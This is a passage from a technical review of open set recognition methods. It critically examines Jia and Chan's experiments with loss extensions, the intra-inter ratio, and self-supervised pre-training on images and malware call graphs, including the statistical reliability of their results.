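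Even a larger gain from pre-training with cross-entropy than with other losses would be ambiguous, because cross-entropy starts from lower scores, which leaves more room for any method to improve them. A method that improves detection without pre-training gives some idea of how much the lower starting scores matter.

### The min-max feature extension

Jia and Chan (2020), in *MMF*, changed the loss instead of the starting weights. Their min-max feature (MMF) extension acts on the class centroids. For class i, let M_i be the largest absolute value among the numbers in its centroid, and m_i the smallest. The extension is

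MMF = max_i m_i − min_i M_i

MMF is the highest of the m_i minus the lowest of the M_i, so reducing it lowers the former and raises the latter. In one network trained on six digits, the largest values (M_i) were 1.8, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.4, and the smallest (m_i) were 0.13, 0.45, 0.27, 0.34, 0.25 and 0.32. MMF was therefore 0.45 − 1.2 = −0.75, and the next step of training would lower the 0.45 and raise the 1.2.

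In that network, the average representation of the unknown digits lay close to the origin, with no value above 0.15 in magnitude, presumably because the network had learned no features for them. Enlarging a known class's strongest feature should therefore move its centroid away from the origin. But when Jia and Chan enlarged only the strongest features, the unknown average moved outwards too, with one feature reaching 1.4 in magnitude. Shrinking the weakest features is meant to counteract this.

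Jia illustrates the effect with the digit 9, whose centroid's distance from the unknown average rose from 2.32 to 2.62. By the same calculation, the distance also rose for 3 and 6 in that illustration but fell for 0, 2 and 4, and the mean distance over the six digits stayed at about 2.4. Any gain in detection must therefore have come at least partly from something else, such as a change in how widely the inputs spread around the centroids and the unknown average.

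With ii loss or triplet loss, training minimises L + λ·MMF, where L is the original loss and λ sets the weight of MMF. With cross-entropy, each training step updates the network twice, once for MMF and once for cross-entropy, which nearly doubled the training time on the digits, from 119 to 230 seconds. The table gives the AUROC without and with MMF, averaged over 30 runs. None of the networks was pre-trained.

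| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Triplet loss | ii loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.926 → 0.948 | 0.950 → 0.959 | 0.958 → 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 → 0.598 | 0.611 → 0.625 | 0.639 → 0.642 |
| Windows malware | 0.915 → 0.950 | 0.924 → 0.943 | 0.939 → 0.946 |
| Android malware | 0.751 → 0.821 | 0.827 → 0.838 | 0.843 → 0.869 |

The gain was largest with cross-entropy on all four datasets. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for pre-training, but here it appeared without pre-training. If pre-training also helps cross-entropy most, that will fit the hypothesis without showing that the pretext task contributed anything a better loss could not. The results with and without pre-training are closely comparable for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because Jia and Chan report the same starting scores in their tests of pre-training.

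MMF did not help on every measure. It gave a statistically significant improvement in 16 of 24 comparisons, counting both the full and the partial AUROC. With cross-entropy on the digits, the partial AUROC fell slightly, from 0.0765 to 0.0744, so the gain in full AUROC came from thresholds with many false alarms. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, MMF improved the ranking of the inputs, but at the 99th-percentile threshold F1 rose from 0.567 to 0.599 for the known classes and fell from 0.370 to 0.327 for the unknown class. The value of the extension's second term is also doubtful with cross-entropy, because enlarging the strongest features alone gave a higher AUROC on both image datasets (0.952 and 0.610) than the full extension.

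### The intra-inter ratio

To compare representations without going through a detector, Jia and Chan propose the intra-inter ratio (IIR). For each known class k it divides the average distance of the members from their centroid by the distance to the nearest other centroid, and then averages over the K known classes:

IIR = (1/K) Σ_k (intra_k / inter_k)

In the example on the line, the members of each class are on average 1 away from their centroid and the centroids are 5 apart, so both classes have a ratio of 1/5 and the IIR is 0.2. The IIR uses plain distances; squared distances would give 0.04. A lower IIR means the classes are more compact relative to the gaps between them. Unlike ii loss, the IIR stays the same when every number doubles, so a network cannot improve the IIR just by producing larger outputs.

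Jia suggests 0.5 as a reference point. If each class filled a sphere whose radius was its average distance, two equal spheres would touch at a ratio of 0.5. But real classes have members beyond the average distance, so they can also overlap at ratios below 0.5.

After fine-tuning, Jia and Chan found a correlation of −0.88 between the IIR and the overall F1 score, and they conclude that methods that improve the ratio can improve open set recognition. The correlation is strong, but it is weak evidence about unknown classes because the IIR is computed only from known classes. In the example, the IIR is 0.2 wherever the unknown inputs fall. If they fall at 3.5, their outlier score is 6.25, which exceeds every known input's score of 1, and the AUROC is 1. If they fall exactly on the centroids, their score is 0 and so is the AUROC.

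Overall F1 also mostly measures performance on known classes. Compact, well-separated known classes are easier to classify, which alone could produce much of the correlation. The figure also appears to pool several datasets. If so, some of the correlation would only reflect that photographs are harder to cluster and classify than pictures of clothing.

In Jia and Chan's experiments on Fashion-MNIST, pre-training with Barlow Twins before cross-entropy raised overall F1 from 0.667 to 0.704 but lowered F1 for the unknown class from 0.559 to 0.506. The ratio apparently improved, since the only case they name where it didn't is Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10. In a later experiment by Jia, accuracy on labelled, newly discovered and unknown classes together had a weaker correlation with the ratio, at −0.63.

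Research on related measures suggests that compactness helps detection but makes features less useful for classifying images from other datasets. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The layer with more compact classes had a lower average detection error over eight outside datasets (83.2% against 90.9%) but a higher error when used to classify the images in those datasets (63.5% against 52.6%).

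Jia and Chan adapted their ratio from *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020), which found no consistent relationship between a similar ratio and performance when the test data differed from the training data. On two of its three datasets, birds and cars, performance was better when the ratio was higher, meaning that classes were less compact relative to their separation. The paper's explanation is that compressing features too far does harm. Its task was to compare new inputs with each other, which requires features that distinguish one new class from another. A detector doesn't need those features, but it does need at least one that distinguishes the new class from the known ones, and the IIR does not measure whether fine-tuning has kept it.

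## Does pre-training on the known classes improve detection of unknown ones?

Two studies by Jia and Chan vary both the pretext task and the fine-tuning loss, so their results can test the prediction that pre-training helps most with cross-entropy. Jia and Chan first compared the detransformation autoencoder (DTAE) with other pretext tasks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They later tested feature decoupling and Barlow Twins on Fashion-MNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10 and two collections of malware. In both studies, they pre-trained the networks on only the six known classes and used the centroid rule to detect unknown inputs. The main results are averages over 30 runs, ten on each of three random choices of known classes.

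### Results for each loss

The table gives the AUROC from the DTAE study. RotNet predicts how an image was rotated, DTAE undoes the rotation, and TAE reconstructs the rotated image.

| Loss and dataset | No pre-training | Autoencoder | RotNet | TAE | DTAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MNIST | 0.9255 | 0.9410 | 0.9367 | 0.9477 | 0.9523 |
| Cross-entropy, Fashion-MNIST | 0.7175 | 0.7346 | 0.7364 | 0.7389 | 0.7490 |
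| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.5803 | 0.6114 | 0.6124 | 0.6012 | 0.6183 |
| Triplet loss, MNIST | 0.9496 | 0.9563 | 0.9342 | 0.9531 | 0.9543 |
| Triplet loss, Fashion-MNIST | 0.7160 | 0.7254 | 0.7435 | 0.7271 | 0.7441 |
| Triplet loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.6106 | 0.6251 | 0.6285 | 0.6114 | 0.6327 |
| ii loss, MNIST | 0.9578 | 0.9560 | 0.9530 | 0.9515 | 0.9566 |
| ii loss, Fashion-MNIST | 0.7684 | 0.7636 | 0.7703 | 0.7657 | 0.7802 |
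| ii loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.6392 | 0.6320 | 0.6478 | 0.6214 | 0.6520 |

With cross-entropy, every pretext task raised the AUROC on every dataset, and DTAE raised it most. With triplet loss, pre-training raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, but RotNet on the digits lowered it from 0.9496 to 0.9342.

With ii loss, pre-training lowered the AUROC in 8 of 12 cases. The plain autoencoder and TAE did worse than no pre-training on all three datasets, and the largest drop was 0.018, for TAE on CIFAR-10. DTAE lowered the AUROC from 0.9578 to 0.9566 on the digits and raised it by about 0.01 on the other two datasets.

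Averaged over the three datasets, DTAE added 0.032 with cross-entropy, 0.018 with triplet loss and 0.008 with ii loss. This is the predicted order, but cross-entropy also had the lowest starting score on two of the three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, where cross-entropy and triplet loss started with almost the same score (0.7175 and 0.7160), DTAE added similar amounts, 0.032 and 0.028. This one comparison suggests that the starting score explains much of the difference in gain between these two losses.

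The choice of loss mattered more than pre-training. On all three datasets, ii loss without pre-training beat cross-entropy with DTAE. On the digits, it also beat every pre-trained network in the table, and adding the min-max feature extension instead of pre-training raised its score to 0.965. On clothing and photographs, ii loss with DTAE had the highest score in the table, so pre-training can add a little to a loss that already suits the centroid rule.

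### Which part of the pretext task helps

DTAE scored higher than TAE in all nine rows, which shows that undoing the rotation helps. Adding rotated images alone did not reliably help. On CIFAR-10, TAE scored at least 0.010 lower than the plain autoencoder with every loss, and the results on the other two datasets were mixed.

DTAE's average advantage over TAE was 0.004 on digits, 0.014 on clothing and 0.023 on photographs. The advantage on digits may be small because some rotated digits look like other digits, as 6 and 9 do. However, scores on digits were already high, which left less room for improvement.

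Round digits may also explain RotNet's poor result on MNIST, since a 0 looks much the same at several angles. Jia gives confusion matrices, which count how often a network assigned each label to each class, for single runs with cross-entropy. After RotNet pre-training, the network recognised 329 of 980 zeros but 917 of 1,032 twos. Without pre-training it recognised only 31 zeros, so RotNet did not make zeros worse in this comparison. Jia also writes that DTAE nearly doubled RotNet's count of correct zeros, but the matrix printed for DTAE is for clothing, with 1,000 test images per class. The explanation is plausible, but these matrices do not establish it, and none of them is for triplet loss, where RotNet did harm.

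Jia's plots of the representations after pre-training support one difference between the tasks more clearly. On Fashion-MNIST, RotNet grouped images more by angle than by type of clothing, while DTAE grouped them more by type of clothing, as their training targets would suggest.

### Detection with few false alarms

The gains look smaller at thresholds that someone might use in practice. The table gives the partial AUROC as the average share of unknown inputs detected at false positive rates up to 10%, where chance gives 5%.

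| Dataset | OpenMax | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with DTAE | ii loss | ii loss with DTAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.0% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.0% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

On CIFAR-10, even the best pre-trained network missed about nine in ten unknown photographs in this range. Even if the improvement from 7.0% to 8.6% were statistically reliable, it would not make the detector useful.

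OpenMax, which had no pre-training, reached an AUROC of 0.675 on CIFAR-10, higher than any pre-trained network in either study. The best pre-trained network, DTAE with ii loss, reached 0.652. But at low false positive rates, OpenMax detected only 6% of unknown photographs, fewer than any other network. Its advantage comes from thresholds at which it also rejects many known photographs. OpenMax would be the better choice on this dataset for a system that can tolerate those false alarms, but none of these methods works well when false alarms must be rare.

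### F1 for the unknown class

DTAE raised F1 for the unknown class with all three losses on all three datasets.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.756 → 0.858 | 0.559 → 0.569 | 0.370 → 0.473 |
| Triplet loss | 0.830 → 0.851 | 0.506 → 0.546 | 0.452 → 0.472 |
| ii loss | 0.883 → 0.889 | 0.587 → 0.606 | 0.357 → 0.425 |

Pre-training with the wrong pretext task could considerably lower F1 for the unknown class. With ii loss on CIFAR-10, the plain autoencoder lowered it from 0.357 to 0.253, and TAE lowered it to 0.210. OpenMax reached 0.541 on the same dataset.

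A higher F1 for the unknown class does not always mean that the network catches more unknown inputs. Jia's confusion matrices for the digits show this for RotNet:

| One run with cross-entropy | No pre-training | RotNet |
|---|---|---|
| Known digits wrongly rejected, of 5,971 | 5,345 | 1,789 |
| Unknown digits rejected, of 4,029 | 3,903 | 3,725 |
| F1 for the unknown class | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The pre-trained network caught 178 fewer unknown digits, but its F1 was higher because it rejected far fewer known digits, which raised the precision of the "unknown" label. This improvement is useful, but it depends on the known classes and the threshold as much as on the recognition of new classes.

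In this run, the network without pre-training rejected 90% of the known test digits, although its threshold should accept 99% of the training digits. This gap is surprising because MNIST's training and test digits are very similar, and Jia does not explain it. If other runs failed the same way, part of pre-training's large F1 gain on MNIST would come from avoiding these failures.

### Fewer known classes, and the cost of training

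Jia and Chan also varied the number of known clothing classes from eight out of ten (8% openness) down to two (44% openness), using only cross-entropy. With many known classes, networks with and without pre-training performed similarly. As the number fell, the AUROC dropped rapidly without pre-training and more slowly with it. DTAE did best overall.

This fits the account of cross-entropy given above. With two known classes, the loss depends on a single difference between scores, so five of the six directions in the representation can change without affecting it. The initial weights could then strongly affect the distances that the centroid rule uses. However, reducing the number of known classes also reduces the number of training images, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. It also does not show whether detection with ii loss, which acts on distances in every direction, would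 drop as much without pre-training.

DTAE took roughly twice as long to pre-train as the plain autoencoder, at 145 seconds versus 70 on the clothing and 182 versus 86 on the photographs. With cross-entropy, its AUROC was 0.007 to 0.014 higher than the plain autoencoder's across the three datasets. The extra time affects only training, because pre-training does not change the size or speed of the final network.

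### Feature decoupling on images and malware

Feature decoupling adds rotation prediction to DTAE but gives that task separate features, which are discarded during fine-tuning. Jia and Chan tested feature decoupling with cross-entropy and triplet loss, but not with ii loss, for which pre-training had helped least.

The malware datasets contain 10,260 Windows programs from nine families and 986 Android programs, also from nine families. For each program, a matrix records which groups of functions call which others. In the pretext task, Jia and Chan randomly reorder the groups, and the decoder has to restore the original matrix. Reordering changes the matrix but loses no information about the calls, unlike dropping nodes or sampling subgraphs.

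The table gives the average AUROC and its spread, presumably the standard deviation over the 30 runs.

| Loss and dataset | No pre-training | RotNet | Barlow Twins | DTAE | Feature decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Fashion-MNIST | 0.717 ± 0.036 | 0.736 ± 0.047 | 0.719 ± 0.034 | 0.748 ± 0.040 | 0.771 ± 0.032 |
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 0.580 ± 0.046 | 0.612 ± 0.040 | 0.606 ± 0.017 | 0.618 ± 0.019 | 0.628 ± 0.012 |
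| Cross-entropy, Windows | 0.914 ± 0.030 | 0.911 ± 0.032 | 0.915 ± 0.022 | 0.941 ± 0.018 | 0.945 ± 0.010 |
| Cross-entropy, Android | 0.853 ± 0.082 | 0.870 ± 0.059 | 0.850 ± 0.068 | 0.855 ± 0.079 | 0.876 ± 0.047 |
| Triplet loss, Fashion-MNIST | 0.716 ± 0.037 | 0.743 ± 0.028 | 0.709 ± 0.041 | 0.744 ± 0.028 | 0.758 ± 0.030 |
| Triplet loss, CIFAR-10 | 0.610 ± 0.026 | 0.628 ± 0.015 | 0.621 ± 0.016 | 0.632 ± 0.015 | 0.636 ± 0.016 |
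| Triplet loss, Windows | 0.923 ± 0.028 | 0.924 ± 0.018 | 0.918 ± 0.018 | 0.928 ± 0.017 | 0.941 ± 0.014 |
| Triplet loss, Android | 0.868 ± 0.046 | 0.870 ± 0.036 | 0.871 ± 0.035 | 0.879 ± 0.030 | 0.876 ± 0.029 |

Feature decoupling beat no pre-training in all eight rows, by 0.008 to 0.054, and the gain was larger with cross-entropy than with triplet loss on each dataset. It also beat DTAE in seven of the eight rows, which supports the idea that representing the angle separately improves the content features. It raised F1 for the unknown class in all eight rows, for example from 0.369 to 0.514 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy.

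Feature decoupling's advantage on malware is less consistent than Jia and Chan claim. They write that it was best in all the malware comparisons, but it was best or tied for best in only four of eight, counting both full and partial AUROC. On Android malware with triplet loss, its partial AUROC was 0.025, slightly below the 0.027 without pre-training.

Barlow Twins scored slightly lower than no pre-training, by at most 0.007, in three rows: Android malware with cross-entropy, and clothing and Windows malware with triplet loss. The harm is clearer in the F1 for the unknown class, which fell in five of eight cases. With triplet loss on clothing, it dropped from 0.505 to 0.433. These results are for Jia and Chan's six-output version of the method.

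Plots of Windows malware after fine-tuning with triplet loss suggest one way pre-training might interfere with the centroid rule. Networks pre-trained with RotNet, Barlow Twins or DTAE tended to split a known family into several clusters, while networks with feature decoupling or no pre-training kept each family more compact. If a family forms two clusters, its centroid lies between them, so members of the family get high outlier scores and an unknown program near the centroid gets a low one.

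The averages are consistent with this explanation. On Windows malware with triplet loss, the three methods that split families changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.005, while feature decoupling raised it by 0.018. But the plots cover only one choice of known families, and reducing six dimensions to two can make a single cluster look like several.

### Detection without any labels

Jia and Chan also tried to detect unknown classes without fine-tuning. They used the K-means algorithm to divide the pre-trained representations into six clusters, and used the cluster centres in place of the class centroids. This tests the pretext task's contribution more directly, although the method still requires the number of known classes as input. The table gives the average AUROC over nine runs, three on each of three splits.

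| Pretext task | Fashion-MNIST | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|
| RotNet | 0.519 ± 0.089 | 0.587 ± 0.063 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.463 ± 0.059 | 0.537 ± 0.120 |
| DTAE | 0.639 ± 0.083 | 0.639 ± 0.083 |
| Feature decoupling | 0.655 ± 0.053 | 0.686 ± 0.092 |

RotNet was close to chance on the clothing, as expected if its representations mainly record the angle. Feature decoupling was clearly above chance on average. It scored 0.655 without labels and 0.771 with labels and cross-entropy. Jia and Chan suggest that this gap "might not be huge", but the version without labels improved on chance (0.5) by only a little over half as much as the version with them.

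Some figures from this experiment are probably errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the partial AUROCs for DTAE and feature decoupling are 0.032 ± 0.006 and 0.034 ± 0.006, the same as those for networks fine-tuned with labels and cross-entropy. These matches are therefore not reliable evidence that labels make no difference at low false positive rates. The full AUROC for DTAE, including the spread, is also identical on Fashion-MNIST and the malware data, so at least one of those entries is doubtful. Jia repeats all these values in the dissertation, but Jia and Chan leave the experiment out of the later version of their feature decoupling paper.

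### How reliable are the gains?

In all eight rows of the feature decoupling table, DTAE's gain over no pre-training was smaller than the spread between runs without pre-training. Feature decoupling's gain was larger than that spread in four rows. A single pre-trained network could therefore easily do worse than a single network trained from scratch. The difference between two averages can still be reliable, because averaging over many runs reduces random variation.

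Take DTAE with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, which raised the AUROC from 0.580 ± 0.046 to 0.618 ± 0.019. If s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads and n is the number of independent runs in each average, the standard error of the difference is

√[(s₁² + s₂²) / n]

With n = 30, the standard error is 0.009. The gain of 0.038 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

But the 30 runs cover only three choices of known classes, out of 210 ways to pick six classes from ten. The ten runs on each choice have different random starting weights but the same known and unknown classes. If most of the spread came from the choice of classes, n would effectively be 3 and the standard error would be 0.029. The gain would then be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

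The truth probably lies between these two calculations. If both methods used the same three splits, comparing them split by split would remove much of the variation in difficulty, but neither study reports results for each split. Jia and Chan's t-tests, at 95% confidence, appear to treat the 30 runs as independent. If so, a significant result shows that a method helped on these three splits but is much weaker evidence that it would help on others.

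DTAE outperformed no pre-training in eight of nine comparisons in its own study, and feature decoupling outperformed it in all eight of its AUROC averages. But these comparisons share datasets and probably splits, so they are not independent evidence. The feature decoupling study also appears to reuse earlier runs. Its averages for no pre-training, RotNet and DTAE on the two image datasets match those of the DTAE study to within about 0.001, so it adds no new evidence about DTAE on images.

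Some of feature decoupling's gain may also come from picking the best of several attempts on the test set. Jia and Chan chose the sizes of its two groups of features by comparing results across datasets, and they do not say whether those results came from data separate from the test set.

Pre-training also made results more consistent in several cases. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the spread of the AUROC fell from 0.046 without pre-training to 0.012 with feature decoupling. On Fashion-MNIST, the spread of F1 for known classes fell from 0.102 to 0.024. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preventing unusually bad runs, which a better training procedure might achieve without a pretext task.

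The networks are small and leave plenty of room for such improvements. No method achieved an F1 above 0.65 for the known classes on greyscale CIFAR-10. It is also unclear how much dropout Jia and Chan used. Dropout limits overfitting by switching off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. Both papers give a "keep probability" of 0.2, which would switch off 80% of the units, while Jia gives a dropout rate of 0.2, which would switch off 20%. The difference could strongly affect the networks without pre-training.

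### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of either study. *Open Horizons* (2025) uses similar data, with the first six CIFAR-10 classes as known, but trains a linear classifier with cross-entropy on top of each of three frozen encoders. It therefore compares existing representations and cannot test whether a pretext task gives fine-tuning a better starting point.

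*Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024) tests a two-stage approach that pre-trains a network with a contrastive loss and then fine-tunes the whole network with cross-entropy. This approach performed worse than the paper's own method for open set recognition, which continues to learn from unlabelled test data. The paper suggests that the pretext task may not suit classification, and that the learned features may be too general to help detect unknown classes. The second suggestion contradicts the usual argument for pre-training, that broader features should help. But the pre-training data included unlabelled test images, some from unknown classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about pre-training on known classes alone.

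## When does the choice of transformation do harm?

Pre-training with an unsuitable transformation can make a detector perform far worse than starting from random weights. In the clearest example, *Representation Learning with Function Call Graph Transformations for Malware Open Set Recognition*, Jia and Chan pre-trained a detransformation autoencoder (DTAE) with four transformations, two that reorder the input and two that delete parts of it.

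### Four ways to alter a call graph

As in the malware tests of feature decoupling, the network receives each program as a matrix of the calls between its groups of functions. To build this function call graph, Jia and Chan disassemble the program and group functions with similar instructions, and each group becomes a vertex. The matrix has 67 by 67 entries, with a 1 wherever the group in that row calls the group in that column. The order of the groups is arbitrary. The four transformations are:

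- **FCG-shift** moves all vertices a random number of places to the left in the order. Those that drop off the front rejoin at the end.
- **FCG-random** puts the vertices in a random order.
- **Node dropping** deletes some vertices and their edges.
- **Subgraph sampling** takes a random walk along the edges and keeps only the part of the graph that it reaches.

Suppose a program has five groups and F1 calls F2 and F4. The first row of the matrix has a 1 in columns 2 and 4. After a shift by one place, F1 comes last and its row has a 1 in columns 1 and 3, although the calls are the same. Shifting can put five groups in only five orders, while random reordering can put them in 120, so FCG-random gives the network much more varied inputs.

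Jia and Chan expected the deletions to do harm because call graphs consist of many small, disconnected pieces. The average Windows graph has about 28 vertices in 15 pieces, and a random walk cannot leave the piece it starts in. They estimate that subgraph sampling discards more than 90% of the information, since it loses 14 of the 15 pieces. But by their statistics, an average piece holds 16% of the vertices in a Windows graph and 7% in an Android graph, so the loss on Windows is probably closer to 84%.

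Reordering can also lose information. If a given row stands for the same group of functions in every program, a program in which F1 calls only F2 and one in which F3 calls only F4 can produce identical reordered copies, so the decoder can't determine which program to rebuild, as with the two four-pixel images. This should be rare in larger graphs, where the pattern of calls usually identifies the original.

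### A threshold in standard deviations

The study also replaces the 99th-percentile threshold of the centroid rule. For each known class k, Jia and Chan measure the distances of the training examples from the centroid μ_k and compute their mean m_k and standard deviation s_k. The outlier score of an input with representation z is

score = min_k | ‖z − μ_k‖ − m_k | / s_k

The system chooses the class with the lowest score, but rejects the input if that score exceeds 3. For a class with a mean distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an input at distance 3 scores 2 and an input at distance 4 scores 4. An input exactly on the centroid also scores 4, because the formula counts deviations in both directions, so the system rejects it unless another class gives it a score of 3 or less.

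The number 3 comes from the normal distribution, which has 99.7% of its values within three standard deviations of the mean. Distances may not follow that distribution, and in an arbitrary distribution only eight in nine values are guaranteed to fall within that range. In practice, the rule did about as well as the percentile. Without pre-training, using the rule instead of the percentile changed overall F1 by between −0.013 and +0.021.

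### What the deletions did

The table gives the average AUROC, again over 30 runs on three choices of known families.

| Data and loss | No pre-training | FCG-shift | FCG-random | Node dropping | Subgraph sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, cross-entropy | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.626 |
| Windows, triplet loss | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.919 | 0.723 |
| Android, cross-entropy | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.418 |
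| Android, triplet loss | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.427 |

Reordering raised the AUROC in every row, and on Windows with cross-entropy FCG-random did as well as the feature decoupling that Jia and Chan developed later. Subgraph sampling lowered the AUROC severely. On the Android data it fell below 0.5, so unknown programs tended to get lower outlier scores than known ones. With cross-entropy, the drops exceed seven standard errors on both datasets, even if the 30 runs are counted as only three independent results. The harm from node dropping is less certain. On Windows with cross-entropy, the AUROC fell by only 0.004, which is well within the noise.

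The F1 scores show that subgraph sampling did more than make the network less sensitive to unknown classes. Each cell gives the F1 score for the known classes, then for the unknown class, and all scores use the new threshold.

| Data and loss | No pre-training | FCG-shift | FCG-random | Node dropping | Subgraph sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, cross-entropy | 0.890 / 0.663 | 0.896 / 0.765 | 0.898 / 0.774 | 0.852 / 0.715 | 0.000 / 0.384 |
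| Windows, triplet loss | 0.903 / 0.749 | 0.906 / 0.758 | 0.906 / 0.763 | 0.884 / 0.736 | 0.014 / 0.372 |
| Android, cross-entropy | 0.705 / 0.512 | 0.743 / 0.612 | 0.647 / 0.608 | 0.684 / 0.636 | 0.006 / 0.616 |
| Android, triplet loss | 0.771 / 0.827 | 0.745 / 0.744 | 0.776 / 0.819 | 0.679 / 0.768 | 0.011 / 0.657 |

After subgraph sampling, F1 for the known classes was practically zero, apparently because the system rejected almost every program. Rejecting all of them would give an unknown-class F1 of 0.384 if about 24% of the test programs were unknown. F1 counts a wrongly rejected program as an error even if the network would have named the right family, so the near-zero score does not prove that the network confused the families. But together with the poor AUROC, it suggests that the network learned almost nothing useful.

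Jia and Chan blame the lost information. This explains why the encoder learned little from pre-training, but not why fine-tuning it on complete, labeled graphs then worked so much worse than training from random weights. The encoder may have collapsed. If a fragment contains little information about the rest of the graph, the decoder can do nearly as well by always producing an average matrix, whatever the encoder's input. If the encoder's units then output zero for every program, no gradient passes through them and fine-tuning cannot make them active again. The study does not test this explanation.

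Even reordering lowered F1 in some cases on the Android data. With cross-entropy, FCG-random reduced F1 for the known classes from 0.705 to 0.647 and overall F1 from 0.678 to 0.641. With triplet loss, FCG-shift reduced F1 for the unknown class from 0.827 to 0.744 and overall F1 from 0.779 to 0.745. These drops are at most about two standard errors, so they may be due to chance. The small gains in AUROC on the same data are no more certain, and Jia and Chan tested significance only against OpenMax, which scored 0.457 on this data.

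In one Windows run, FCG-random with cross-entropy raised the system's rejection rate for unknown programs from 48% to 73%, but it also raised the wrongful rejection rate for the known Vundo family from 25% to 52%.

The deletions come from *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020), which found them generally beneficial on its collections of molecules and social networks. The same paper found that randomly adding and removing edges helped on social networks but hurt on some molecules. *AutoGCL* (2021) described the contribution of subgraph sampling as very limited or even negative. Both papers used contrastive learning, in which the encoder only has to match two altered copies of a graph, whereas DTAE has to rebuild the whole graph from what remains, which is much harder after a deletion. The data and pretext task in the malware experiment both differed from those in the two papers,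 so small, disconnected graphs may be only part of the reason for the harm.

### Matching the transformation to the anomalies

Images show a similar dependence on the transformation. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, compared 13 transformations on 420 detection tasks. Their detectors learn from a single normal class and have no fine-tuning stage, so the pretext task directly determines the outlier score:

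- A denoising autoencoder, with any of the 13 transformations as the damage, uses its error in rebuilding the untransformed test input as the outlier score. With rotation, its training is that of DTAE.
- DeepSAD pulls the representations of normal images towards a centre c and pushes those of transformed copies away from it, with the loss ‖f(x) − c‖ + 1/‖f(aug(x)) − c‖ for an image x and its transformed copy aug(x).
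- An augmentation predictor names the transformation, as RotNet does, and gives a high score to inputs on which it fails.

In 360 of the tasks, one class of a dataset is normal and another is anomalous. In the other 60, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies from normal images by erasing a patch, flipping the image vertically or inverting its colours. The table gives the denoising autoencoder's average AUROC on CIFAR-10.

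| Transformation in training | Erased patch | Flipped | Inverted | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a patch | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| Flip | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| Invert colours | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 | 0.690 |
| Rotate, flip and move | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.621 |

All three detectors did best on artificial anomalies when their training copies had been made with the same transformation as the anomalies. The amount of change also mattered. When the anomalies had erased patches averaging 19% of the image's width, training with patches of up to 40% helped the autoencoder, but patches of 60% or more made it worse than a plain autoencoder.

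No single transformation corresponds to a change of class, which is the change that matters for open set recognition. Of the four transformations in the table, flipping worked best for the autoencoder, inversion for DeepSAD and the combined geometric changes for the predictor. Across the 360 class-based tasks, rotating and flipping helped the autoencoder and DeepSAD most, probably because many objects have a usual orientation. Five of the 13 transformations made DeepSAD significantly worse than it was without transformed copies.

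Detection of particular classes can also get worse even when the average improves. With airplanes as the normal class, rotation improved DeepSAD's average but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks, which the version without transformations had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the transformation is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers must choose for each task. They object when researchers choose it by looking at the test anomalies, because nobody could do that in real use.

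The advice to match the anomalies does not apply directly to pre-training. In one task using photographs of house numbers, the digit 6 was the normal class and 9 was the anomaly. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.549, and one trained to undo rotations reached 0.903. The second network turned each 9 into a 6, which produced a large reconstruction error that could be used to detect the 9. The same behaviour would harm the centroid rule, because the encoder would tend to place the 9s among the 6s.

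A transformation that resembles the unknown classes therefore helps when a detector treats transformed copies as anomalies, as DeepSAD does. It may hurt when a detector trains its encoder to represent a transformed copy and its original similarly, as DTAE does.

There may also be no good transformation to choose. On tabular data, *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023) found that none of the pretext tasks tested beat measuring the distance to the nearest neighbours in the raw data. The paper suggests this is because self-supervision adds irrelevant directions to the representation.

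### Transformed copies that keep their class label

Ordinary supervised training also uses transformed copies, and gives each copy the label of the original. In *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) argue that this can teach a network to accept unknown classes. If a rotated 6 keeps the label "6", the network learns to accept something that looks like a 9.

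They want transformations that add variety to prevent overfitting but still produce images that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they train a network without the transformation and test how well its maximum softmax probability separates transformed images from originals. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.60 for erasing small patches and 0.90 for rotation.

They then trained small vision transformers on six of ten classes and used the maximum softmax probability to detect the other four. The networks had been pre-trained on computer-generated fractals, so the pre-training data did not include the unknown classes. AutoAugment, in the table, is a ready-made mixture of colour and shape changes.

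| Dataset | Erased patches | AutoAugment | Flip and rotate | Flip, rotate and AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.899 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.795 |

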